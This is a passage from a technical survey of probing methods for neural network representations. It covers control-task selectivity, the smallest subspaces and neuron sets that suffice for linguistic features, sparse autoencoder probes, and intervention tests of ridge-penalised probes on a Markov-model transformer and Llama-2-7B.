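| Llama 3 8B | 91.2 / 4.1 | 97.1 / 51.6 | 97.4 / 48.2 | 97.6 / 47.4 | 96.2 / 49.7 |

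In both BERT and ELMo, selectivity keeps rising with depth after accuracy has peaked. In Llama, selectivity peaks a quarter of the way up the layers and accuracy peaks at three quarters, so deeper layers are not always more selective.

The study's other task, predicting a word's lexeme, can be used to check the word-identity explanation because it measures fairly directly how easily a probe can recognise the word. In Gemma 2 2B, lexeme accuracy is 94.4 percent at the embeddings, then 81.7, 69.4, 79.2 and 72.8 percent at increasing depths. Control accuracy for inflection at the same depths is 80.5, 50.8, 39.8, 50.8 and 43.6 percent. The two accuracies fall and rise together, and selectivity is highest in the middle of the network, where words are hardest to recognise. In BERT Base, both accuracies decline steadily with depth.

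Models also change places when they are ranked by selectivity instead of accuracy. At the last layer, Llama 3 8B Instruct has the highest inflection accuracy of the 20 models, at 96.7 percent, but the lowest selectivity, at 47.8 points. DeBERTa V3 Large, a relative of BERT, is about a point less accurate and has the highest selectivity, at 68.1 points. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers and DeBERTa's have 1,024, so a linear probe on Llama has four times as many weights to memorise with, and the penalty in this study is too weak to compensate. The gap in selectivity therefore does not show that DeBERTa encodes inflection better. A fairer comparison would first reduce all vectors to the same number of dimensions.

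Switching from a linear probe to an MLP can also reverse a comparison of raw accuracy. Halfway through the network, linear probes for lexemes reach 79.6 percent on Llama 3 8B and 61.0 percent on Qwen2.5 1.5B, while MLPs reach 85.7 and 90.1 percent. Within Qwen, lexeme information appears most accessible at the embeddings and fades towards the middle when measured with a linear probe, but appears more accessible in the middle than at the embeddings when measured with an MLP. Selectivity can't be used to decide which pattern is right, because the lexeme task is itself so close to memorising words.

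Li and Subramani measure the effect of the nonlinear step by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's. For inflection in BERT Base, the difference is −20.9 points at the embeddings and −7.3 at the last layer. The MLP's disadvantage shrinks with depth, which makes sense if there is less word identity left to exploit. The layer that looks most selective also differs between linear probes and MLPs in 8 of the 19 models with results for both, although the margins are often small. In Llama 3 8B, it moves from a quarter of the way through the model to the last layer, where the MLP's lead is under one point.

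On English inflection, Qwen2.5 1.5B is an exception to the general pattern. MLP probes are 4.7 to 10.5 points more selective than linear probes at all five depths. This does not necessarily mean that Qwen encodes inflection nonlinearly. At the embeddings, the MLP probe reached only 66.6 percent on the real task, against 91.3 percent for the linear probe, which suggests that the MLP trained badly. A probe that fits everything poorly can have high selectivity because it also fails on the control labels.

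### When the order changes and when it stays

The reversals in ELMo and the newer language models occur under three conditions. Real accuracies are close to the ceiling, so the layers differ by only a point or two. Word identity predicts most of the labels. And the layers differ in how easily a probe can recognise the word. Rankings by nuclear norm or weight decay can also change because the activations differ in scale, which is unrelated to memorisation. Rankings barely move in two studies from 2026, each of which lacks at least one of the three conditions.

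*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* follows two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, through 19 training checkpoints. For many of its 12 tasks, including parts of speech and named entities, the selectivity curve is almost the accuracy curve shifted down. The control scores hardly change during training, so subtracting them removes roughly the same amount at every checkpoint and leaves the order of the checkpoints unchanged.

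The study uses these curves to identify when a model learns a concept. It compares when selectivity rises fastest with the first peak in Concept Energy, a measure of how strongly the gradients of the training loss concentrate in the directions that the probe uses. The Concept Energy peak comes first for 11 tasks in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, or 10 in both if raw scores replace selectivity. That change moves one task per model between "Concept Energy first" and "tied", and no task reverses its order. These counts compare two events within each task, so they don't show that the order in which the model learns different concepts is equally stable.

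The same study restricted the rank of its part-of-speech probes after training by keeping only the strongest of their 15 directions. Concept Energy peaked at the same checkpoint as with all 15 in 98 percent of cases with eight directions, 81 percent with four, and 42 percent with one. Most of the shifts with one direction were by a single checkpoint.

For lexemes, however, Li and Subramani's probes of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B were more accurate at early training checkpoints than at later ones, while selectivity rose during training. Accuracy and selectivity thus rank the checkpoints in nearly opposite orders. A lexeme label is almost the word's identity, and the ease of recognising a word changes as the model trains.

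The other stable case comes from computer vision. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) probed a network that recognises individual gorillas in photographs to see whether it also encodes their sex and age. They tested the probes only on gorillas that neither the probe nor the network had been trained on, so a probe couldn't inflate its score by memorising the sex of each known gorilla, as a language probe can by memorising the label of each word.

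Probes predicted a gorilla's sex better from the later layers, with a peak AUROC of 0.91. Logistic regression with weight decay and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, gave nearly identical results, so the choice between these linear probes did not affect the conclusion about depth. Even probes trained on one photograph per gorilla, 46 in all, separated the sexes well in the middle and late layers.

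Nolting and colleagues also tried a much cruder probe, the difference between the average activations of males and females, which reached an AUROC of only 0.77. For a yes-or-no label, this difference points in the direction that a linear probe approaches under very strong weight decay. An extreme restriction can make results much worse even when two sensible probes give nearly the same results.

The order of layers can also change with how a researcher selects the best one. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. Choosing the best layer by its score on the test data gave a score 0.034 higher on average than choosing it on separate validation data. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output layer when chosen on test data, but lost to it by more than 0.01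 when chosen on validation data.

Replacing the linear probe with an MLP mattered much less in that study, raising the output layer's score by more than three points in at most 1 of 18 cases. Chance also affected the baseline, since two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average. When layers differ by only a point or two, as many do in the language models above, a change in their order is evidence about the effect of restricting the probe only if the runs are repeated and the layer is chosen separately.

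## The smallest subspace and the smallest set of neurons that suffice

Researchers measure how compactly a layer encodes a property by choosing a target accuracy and looking for the tightest restriction with which a probe still reaches it. The comparisons so far instead fixed the restriction and compared accuracies.

### Parts of speech in ten dimensions or fewer

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, count directions in ELMo and BERT. For each layer, they train a matrix that compresses the representation to $d$ numbers, together with an MLP that predicts the label from those numbers. If $a(d)$ is the accuracy of this probe and $a(D)$ is the accuracy with the full representation, they report the smallest $d$ for which

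$$a(D) - a(d) \leq 0.05.$$

They tried every $d$ from 1 to 32 and only powers of two above that, so a reported value of 256 means the true value could be anywhere from 129 to 256.

A linear probe's accuracy would depend both on how many directions carry the information and on whether a weighted sum can extract it. With an MLP on top, the cap mainly limits the number of directions. Since an MLP can still memorise, Hernandez and Andreas also ran Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They added a third task, dependency labelling, in which the probe predicts the grammatical relation between a word and its head. Its control task assigns each pair of word types one of 45 labels at random.

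Each cell below gives the number of dimensions, with the probe's accuracy in brackets.

| Layer | Tagging | Tagging control | Labels | Labels control | Edges | Edges control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo embeddings | 6 (92%) | 256 (95%) | 5 (86%) | 512 (55%) | 11 (37%) | 13 (76%) |
| ELMo 1 | 5 (93%) | 256 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 512 (40%) | 13 (84%) | 17 (82%) |
| ELMo 2 | 6 (93%) | 256 (82%) | 4 (92%) | 256 (33%) | 21 (79%) | 23 (78%) |
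| BERT embeddings | 4 (81%) | 26 (77%) | 6 (83%) | 256 (47%) | 13 (60%) | 7 (80%) |
| BERT 1 | 5 (84%) | 128 (80%) | 6 (88%) | 256 (43%) | 17 (71%) | 9 (80%) |
| BERT 4 | 6 (88%) | 128 (80%) | 5 (90%) | 256 (38%) | 13 (77%) | 10 (79%) |
| BERT 8 | 7 (88%) | 256 (75%) | 5 (90%) | 64 (25%) | 13 (81%) | 12 (71%) |
| BERT 12 | 10 (85%) | 256 (68%) | 6 (88%) | 24 (20%) | 20 (76%) | 11 (65%) |

A probe needs 4 to 10 dimensions for part-of-speech tagging and 26 to 256 for the control task, which uses random labels. The representations therefore arrange words by part of speech along a few directions, but not by random labels.

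The number of dimensions needed for part-of-speech tagging rises steadily with depth in BERT, from 4 to 10, but accuracy is highest in layers 4 and 8. Part of this rise comes from the definition, because each probe only has to come close to the best accuracy for its own layer. A probe on the embeddings has to reach 81 percent, while one on layer 8 has to reach 88. The definition explains the last layer less well, since that layer needs ten dimensions for a lower accuracy than layer 8 reaches with seven. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that information about parts of speech spreads over more dimensions in deeper layers. The other two tasks show no steady rise, and dependency labels need five or six dimensions at every depth of BERT.

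A relative tolerance can also make a task look compact when the probe has failed to learn it, so a dimension count means little without the accuracy. The control task for dependency labels needs 256 dimensions on BERT's embeddings, where accuracy is 47 percent, and only 24 on its last layer, where accuracy is 20 percent. On a BERT with random weights, one dimension is enough for the same task, because accuracy is only about 11 percent.

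A low dimension count does not always indicate grammatical structure. In BERT, the control task for dependency edges needs fewer dimensions than the real task at every layer. Hernandez and Andreas conjecture that this control is too easy, since it has only three rules and an MLP can find a curved boundary that separates the words according to their rules.

Replacing the MLP with a linear classifier of the same rank shows how much the nonlinear step contributes. On real tagging, the two differ by at most one point at every layer. On the tagging control task, the MLP is ahead by 2 to 18 points, so its extra flexibility mostly helps it memorise. For edges, however, the MLP is up to ten points better on the real task as well.

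Hernandez and Andreas also looked for subspaces inside subspaces. They kept only the tags for verbs, labeled every other word "N/A", and searched for the smallest subspace that reached 95 percent accuracy. They then repeated the search inside that subspace for present-tense verbs alone, and did the same for nouns and proper nouns. In many layers, the noun and verb subspaces had about half as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace that contained them. The evidence for the innermost level is weaker because the tags for present-tense verbs cover only about one in twenty words in the Penn Treebank, so a probe that always predicts "N/A" already scores close to 95 percent.

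### Distances in a syntax tree

The best-known rank curve comes from the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It tests whether a linear map can turn a sentence's word vectors into a picture of its syntax tree, in which words that are close in the tree are close in space. The probe is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows, and the squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

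$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2.$$

Training brings this number as close as possible to the number of edges between the two words in the tree, for every pair of words in a sentence. To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning connect the words in the tree with the smallest total distance and calculate the share of correct edges, ignoring direction.

Without a rank cap, accuracy in the best layer was 77.0 percent for ELMo, 79.8 for the standard BERT and 82.5 for a larger version. A recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings reached 59.8 percent, and linking each word to the next one gives 48.9. When Hewitt and Manning varied the rank $k$, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, although the vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers. They note as a curiosity, without explaining it, that all three networks needed about the same rank.

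Some of the agreement between the three networks may come from the geometry of trees. In an exact embedding of a tree, the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges between them. Such an embedding gives every edge its own perpendicular direction and places each word at the sum of the edges that lead to it from the root. In "dogs chase cats", "chase" is at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1). The squared distance from "chase" to each noun is 1, and between the nouns it is 2. A sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ edges, so an exact embedding needs at least $n-1$ dimensions, or 39 for a 40-word sentence. An approximate embedding can use fewer, and different sentences can share directions, but a good fit to long sentences should still take dozens of dimensions in any network.

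Hernandez and Andreas needed only 13 to 21 dimensions for edges in the contextual layers of the same two families of networks. Their MLP can compute any function of those dimensions and only has to come within five points of its best accuracy, whereas the structural probe has to reproduce every distance in the sentence with a fixed formula. Both figures depend on what the probe does with the compressed representation, so neither is the dimension of syntax itself.

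The rank at which accuracy plateaus has since become a default. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a structural probe of rank 64 on every transformer layer. Fixing the rank makes layers easier to compare, but the study therefore doesn't measure the smallest rank that would suffice for each layer.

### Why neurons can be natural units

Counting neurons makes sense only where single neurons are meaningful, so Gurnee and colleagues read activations just after a nonlinear step rather than in the residual stream. Each transformer layer contains a small network that expands the vector from the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and maps the result back into the stream.

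The residual stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because the rest of the network reads the stream through matrices. Rotating the coordinates and applying the reverse rotation to those matrices would leave the computation essentially unchanged. The coordinates inside the small network do matter, because a function acts on each number separately, and rotating before that function and back afterwards can change the result. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Training can therefore favor aligning useful features with these coordinates.

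Gurnee and colleagues trained one-neuron probes for compound words such as "social security" on the billion-parameter Pythia model. In several early layers, they compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best directions in randomly mixed coordinates. The neurons were more predictive, although the random directions together carried the same information.

### Choosing the neurons

Their main study probes seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 yes-or-no features. The features fall into ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages, the language of parliamentary speeches, LaTeX markup and facts about people. Most features are present in fewer than half of the examples, so they score probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the positive examples and raises few false alarms.

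They compare several ways of choosing the $k$ neurons:

- Mean difference ranks neurons by how far their average activation differs between positive and negative examples.
- Mutual information ranks neurons by how much their activation reduces uncertainty about the label.
- The L1 method trains a probe on many neurons with an L1 penalty and keeps those with the largest weights.
- Adaptive thresholding trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with a smaller $k$ each time. It is the method they use to sweep $k$ from 256 down to 1.
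- Optimal search uses an algorithm that can prove that no other set of $k$ candidates has a lower training loss.

The table gives F1 on held-out data, averaged over models and features at the best-scoring layer, and the running time in seconds. The comparison did not include adaptive thresholding.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
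| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The methods differ far less from each other than from random choice, and the one that needs the least compute does nearly as well as the one that needs the most. Even randomly chosen neurons are fairly informative once there are eight of them.

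To save time, Gurnee and colleagues searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopped the search after a minute, which was often too short for larger $k$. The proof of optimality therefore covers only those 50 neurons. It also holds only for one loss function with a fixed, often strong, weight decay. In principle, the initial filter is the most important limitation, because it would discard a neuron that is useful only for subtracting a disturbance from another neuron. Such a neuron has the same average for both classes.

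### Three neurons for "social security"

Language models process text as pieces called tokens, so they receive "social" and "security" separately and must combine them to represent the meaning of "social security". For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 short texts that end with the phrase and 8,000 whose last two words match the phrase in only one position. They found many individual neurons that each separated the two groups almost perfectly.

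On ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. In the smallest model, a neuron that detected "prime factors" was most active on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Three neurons in the same layer responded to "social security" and usually responded little to phrases containing only one of the two words. All three also responded to unrelated text, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

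An example with invented numbers shows why the sum works. Suppose each of three neurons has activation 1 on "social security", 2 on its own list of unrelated phrases, and 0 on everything else, and no phrase is on two lists. A probe that reads one neuron fails, because any threshold low enough to accept "social security" also accepts the phrases on that neuron's list. The sum of the three neurons is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else, because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. A threshold of 2.5 on the sum is therefore always correct.

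This is an example of superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Here one neuron suffices when the negative examples are carefully matched, but three are needed when they come from text in general, so the smallest sufficient $k$ depends on the choice of negative examples.

The same problem affects neurons that seem to have a single meaning. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw data. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score.

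### Which layers and models a small k favours

Gurnee and colleagues found that compound words were represented mainly in the early layers, by combinations of neurons. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to respond to one kind of context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. The weights also suggest that superposition is more common in the early layers. A simple model of superposition predicts neurons with large incoming weights and large negative constants, and this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

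A probe restricted to one neuron should therefore make middle layers look better than early ones, at least when the negative examples are varied, and raising $k$ to three or more should help the early layers most. This prediction comes from their case studies. Their main curves include only the best layer for each model, so they do not show whether the ranking of layers changes as $k$ grows.

Probes needed fewer neurons on larger models on average, most clearly for programming languages and facts about people. The number changed little with model size for parts of speech and compound words, and for some of the simplest features of the text it was lowest in the smallest models. One explanation is that larger models divide a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and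 shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then score lower on the larger model, even though that model encodes more about capitals.

Larger models also have more neurons to choose from. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 in each of 6 layers, and the largest has 16,384 in each of 32. Because the study reports the best score over layers on the same held-out data, a larger model is more likely to score well by luck. Jeon, Cho and Suh measured a bias of this kind in networks trained on brain recordings. Here the bias is probably small, because there are thousands of examples per feature, but it favours the larger models at every $k$.

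For some properties, a few neurons were not enough. When probes classified factual statements as true or false, accuracy kept rising until they used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 percent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues found no neuron for falsehood, and they think the probe was detecting a general pattern of surprise at an unexpected ending. Sparse probes also did poorly on prefixes and suffixes, which dense probes predicted well.

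### Ten directions or five hundred neurons

These small sets seem to conflict with the results of Hernandez and Andreas, who also counted neurons. In a trained probe with a ten-dimensional projection, they set neurons to zero one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. On BERT, they could cut the 768 neurons to 512 without much loss in tagging, but accuracy on dependency labels began to fall immediately. The smallest sets that stayed within the tolerance contained more than half of the neurons, whereas ten or fewer free directions had been enough.

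It is no surprise that the probe needs more neurons than dimensions, since one dimension can draw on every neuron. The size of the gap is more doubtful, because Hernandez and Andreas did not retrain the probe as they removed neurons. Suppose ten neurons are exact copies that are 1 for verbs and 0 for other words, and a probe averages all ten and answers "verb" if the average exceeds 0.5. If a researcher removes five of them without retraining, the probe still divides by ten, so its result never exceeds 0.5 and it stops finding verbs. This probe needs at least six of the ten neurons, although one would be enough if it were retrained.

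Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, measured both versions on recurrent networks trained either to translate or to predict the next word. They trained a linear probe with a combined L1 and weight-decay penalty and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Then they kept only the top neurons and tested both the original probe and a new one trained on those neurons alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

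| Task and network | All neurons | Top 10%, old probe | Top 10%, retrained | Top 20%, old probe | Top 20%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tagging, translation | 93.5 | 69.8 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 80.6 |
| German tagging, translation | 93.6 | 65.9 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 92.8 | 77.1 |
| English tagging, language model | 92.9 | 54.2 | 85.8 | 72.4 | 89.4 | 62.4 |
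| French tagging, language model | 92.4 | 41.6 | 83.7 | 59.6 | 87.8 | 61.8 |

Under Hernandez and Andreas's tolerance of five points, the number of neurons needed in these figures depends heavily on retraining. Without retraining, 20 percent of the neurons are too few in all four rows. With retraining, 10 percent are enough in both translation networks and 20 percent in both language models. In the English translation network, which has about 2,000 neurons, the number needed drops from more than 400 to at most 200. Lack of retraining could therefore account for much of the gap in BERT.

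Retraining the probe also makes the choice of neurons matter less. In the English translation network, the top 10 percent of neurons beat the bottom 10 percent by 54 points with the old probe and by 8.5 points with a new one. A new probe on the top 10 percent scores below a table of each word's most frequent tag, which reaches 91.6 percent. These neurons suffice in the sense that the new probe scores close to the full probe, but the full probe is only two points better than the table on this task.

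In 2020, Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the representations of each label. They could then get the right probe for any subset of neurons without retraining, by deleting the other neurons' entries from the averages and covariances. This let them start with no neurons and add the most useful one at each step. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) report in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this method solved most of its tasks with few neurons.

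Two other differences probably contribute to the gap. Hernandez and Andreas used one set of neurons to separate 45 tags, while Gurnee and colleagues gave each feature its own set, and small sets can add up to a large one. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that made up a quarter of a tag's total weight. They found fewer than ten for some tags with a small, fixed vocabulary, such as question adverbs, but several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

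The studies also examined different parts of their networks. Hernandez and Andreas used BERT's layer outputs, whose coordinates have no special status, while Gurnee and colleagues used values taken just after a nonlinear step. Recurrent networks also apply nonlinear functions to each neuron separately, which may have helped Dalvi and colleagues. Hernandez and Andreas call their counts an upper bound. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require repeating their search on the same layers and tags and retraining the probe at every step.

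### Good rankings and good classifiers

A small set of neurons can also score well because the classifier that uses it is good. Antverg and Belinkov separate the quality of the neuron ranking from the quality of the classifier by swapping rankings between classifiers. They predicted grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense in nine languages from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

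They compared Dalvi's ranking by linear weights, Torroba Hennigen's Gaussian ranking, and a simple ranking by differences between class averages. They also tried the reverse of each ranking and a random order. They then applied both the linear and the Gaussian classifier to the top $k$ neurons of every ranking.

In almost half of the combinations, proper rankings did better than the random one, which did better than the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the classifier could matter more than the ranking. The Gaussian classifier sometimes did better with random or deliberately bad neurons than the linear classifier did with the neurons it ranked highest. In other cases, the Gaussian model fitted the data so badly that the linear classifier did better even with bad neurons.

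Control tasks suggest that the Gaussian classifier succeeded partly by memorising words. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it was less selective than the linear classifier with every ranking. Most of the part-of-speech tasks were among those where it beat the linear classifier using bad neurons. Many words in those tasks are function words, such as pronouns and articles, whose labels a probe can easily memorise.

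For small sets of neurons, even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but its own ranking was better for large sets. The Gaussian search tests each neuron individually at the first step, but it tests a smaller share of the possible sets at each later step. It also ranks neurons too low if their activations are not bell-shaped. The best ranking for $k = 10$ is therefore not necessarily the best for $k = 200$, and we cannot determine how many neurons a property needs from a single ranking.

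Gurnee and colleagues present optimal search as a remedy. It guarantees that no better set exists among the candidates, but only for the classifier in use. A set that is optimal for a linear probe may work poorly for a Gaussian probe.

### What a sufficient set leaves out

If a one-neuron probe does badly and a three-neuron probe does well, one possible reason is superposition. Another is composition, in which the property is built from simpler features that each have their own neuron.

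A property can be a union of features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so a probe for athletes in general would need several of them. A union is recognisable because only one of its neurons is active for each athlete. A property can also be an intersection of features. A probe for living female footballers might combine a neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. All three are active together, just like the "social security" neurons, so checking which neurons are active together does not distinguish an intersection from superposition. The researcher has to examine how each neuron responds to other text. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the athlete neurons and found that most responded to a sport in general, while the one for ice hockey seemed to respond to Canada.

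The smallest set can also omit neurons that carry relevant information, because if two neurons carry the same information, the probe needs only one of them. Finding the others requires removing the selected neurons and searching again, as many times as necessary.

The size of the smallest sufficient set depends on how the probe is scored. For compound words, a few neurons were enough for a nearly perfect F1, but the probe's loss kept falling as Gurnee and colleagues added more, until it levelled off. The additional neurons increase the distance between positive and negative examples that the probe already labels correctly. Later layers that use the feature could benefit from that distance, so the number of neurons involved may be much higher than the number a classifier needs.

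### Features from sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as combinations of neurons, one option is to find the combinations first and probe those. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each representation $h$ as a short sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes a list $z$ of coefficients, most of them zero, and reconstructs the representation as

$$\hat{h} = b + Dz,$$

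where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps $z$ sparse, without using any labels. A $k$-sparse probe on $z$ then reads $k$ of these learned features.

Limiting a probe to $k$ autoencoder features lies between a rank cap, which allows any directions, and a limit on neurons, which allows only the coordinate axes. The probe chooses from a fixed list of features, which is usually several times longer than the list of neurons. If "social security" had its own feature, that feature could replace the three neurons.

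Learned features bring back some of the old ambiguities. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two common problems. Splitting spreads one concept over several features, so a probe needs a larger $k$. In absorption, a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a feature for animals might stay at zero on the word "dog" because a feature for dogs already covers it. A probe that reads only the animal feature would then miss dogs, although the network represents them as animals. The probe also misses any information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

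Whether autoencoder probes are better than ordinary ones depends a good deal on the comparison. Some studies of text classification found an advantage over probes that read only the last token's representation, but autoencoder probes that pool features over the whole text have more information to use. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues reports that the apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) added ordinary probes that also read the whole text, with trained weights for each position. It also warns that differences in models, data and classifiers prevent a simple verdict across studies. Still, the result is a good reason to give both probes the same text before attributing an advantage to the autoencoder's features.

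New evidence also suggests that plain neurons were a better starting point than many researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "the parents are". Without training a probe, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the choice, kept the top units, and set all the others to their average activation.

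About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely, roughly as few as with autoencoder features. This counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Neurons did somewhat worse than the features under an older method of estimating contributions, so their poor reputation came partly from how researchers ranked them.

The choice of coordinates made a larger difference. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used the output of the small network in each layer instead of the neurons inside it. The output is the neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix, so it contains no information that the neurons lack. This result strongly supports reading neurons directly after the nonlinear step. It also means that needing many output units is weak evidence that the network spreads a property widely.

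The 200 neurons are not directly comparable with the $k$ of a sparse probe. When several neurons are redundant, the network may use all of them, but a probe needs to read only one. A probe can also rely on a neuron that predicts the label well but doesn't affect which verb the model chooses.

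## Testing restricted probes by intervention

A probe may rely on patterns in the activations that later layers don't use. To test whether the network uses a probe's direction, a researcher edits the activations along that direction, runs the remaining layers and checks whether the output changes as expected. The probe's intervention faithfulness is higher when the actual change is closer to the expected one.

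One common edit is a swap between two inputs, a base and a source. If $v$ is a vector of length one along the probe's weights, the researcher replaces the base's representation with

$$h_{\text{base}} + \left(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}}\right)v.$$

The result has the source's value along $v$ and the base's values in all perpendicular directions. If the network uses $v$ for a person's birth year, its answer should move towards the source's birth year.

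A weight penalty can change the result of an intervention, as the earlier example of the loud and quiet neurons shows. Suppose that later layers use only the loud neuron, and that the two inputs differ by two standard deviations in each neuron, or 4 in the loud neuron and 0.2 in the quiet one. The unpenalised probe, with weights of 0.25 and 1.0, points mostly along the quiet neuron. A swap along its direction moves the loud neuron by 0.28, only 7 percent of the difference. With weight decay of $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the swap moves the loud neuron by 3.58, or 89 percent. The unpenalised and penalised probes predict the target almost equally well, lowering the mean squared error by 0.260 and 0.252 respectively.

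### Belief states and birth years

Emneby and colleagues ran such tests on two networks for which they knew the correct output after an edit. The first is a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional representations, which Shai and colleagues had trained in 2024 on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. This process has three states and three symbols.

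The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each of the three hidden states, given the symbols so far. These probabilities make up the belief state, which the probe predicts. Each belief state implies exact probabilities for the next symbol, so the researchers could shift the probe's reading to a new belief state and compare the network's output with the probabilities implied by that state. Their data contained every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, each weighted by its probability.

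The second network is Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. The researchers gave it 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. The probe predicts the birth year from the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the end of the name, at layer 8. To intervene, they swapped the values along the probe's direction between two people. They then compared the model's expected decade, the average of the possible digits weighted by the model's probability for each, with the source person's decade.

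On both networks, they trained an unpenalised probe and about a dozen ridge probes, then kept the ridge probe with the lowest intervention loss, which is the mean squared error of the output after an edit. For reference, they also used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to make interventions succeed. On the Markov model, each method gives a plane instead of a direction, and the angle is the larger of the two angles between planes.

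| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to the direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov transformer | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
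| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

On Llama, the unpenalised probe explains 93 percent of the variance in birth year in its training data, and the ridge probe explains 75 percent. But swapping values along the unpenalised direction gives an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the ridge direction lowers the loss to 7.1, and using the direction trained on interventions lowers it to 6.4. These losses correspond to typical errors of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.5 decades, so even the best direction gives only partial control.

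The ridge direction is 26.3 degrees from the one trained on interventions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so this closeness is not a coincidence. The individual ridge probes were also fitted without the interventions, which were used only to choose among them.

The unpenalised probe's low loss on Llama is partly due to overfitting. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples, a regression would explain about half the variance of even a random target. When the researchers trained the probes on 80 percent of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the unpenalised loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge loss barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. An ordinary test on new data would have exposed the problem.

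Such a test would have been misleading on the Markov model. The unpenalised probe had a lower loss on held-out sequences than the ridge probe (0.00043 against 0.0049), but editing along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect. A probe can therefore generalise better than another and still be much worse for intervention.

### Why both too little and too much penalty fail

By the ridge formula, a direction with very little variance can get a large weight from a tiny covariance when there is no penalty. On the Markov model, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5 percent of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation of about $10^{-9}$ is below the usual rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so this direction may contain only numerical noise.

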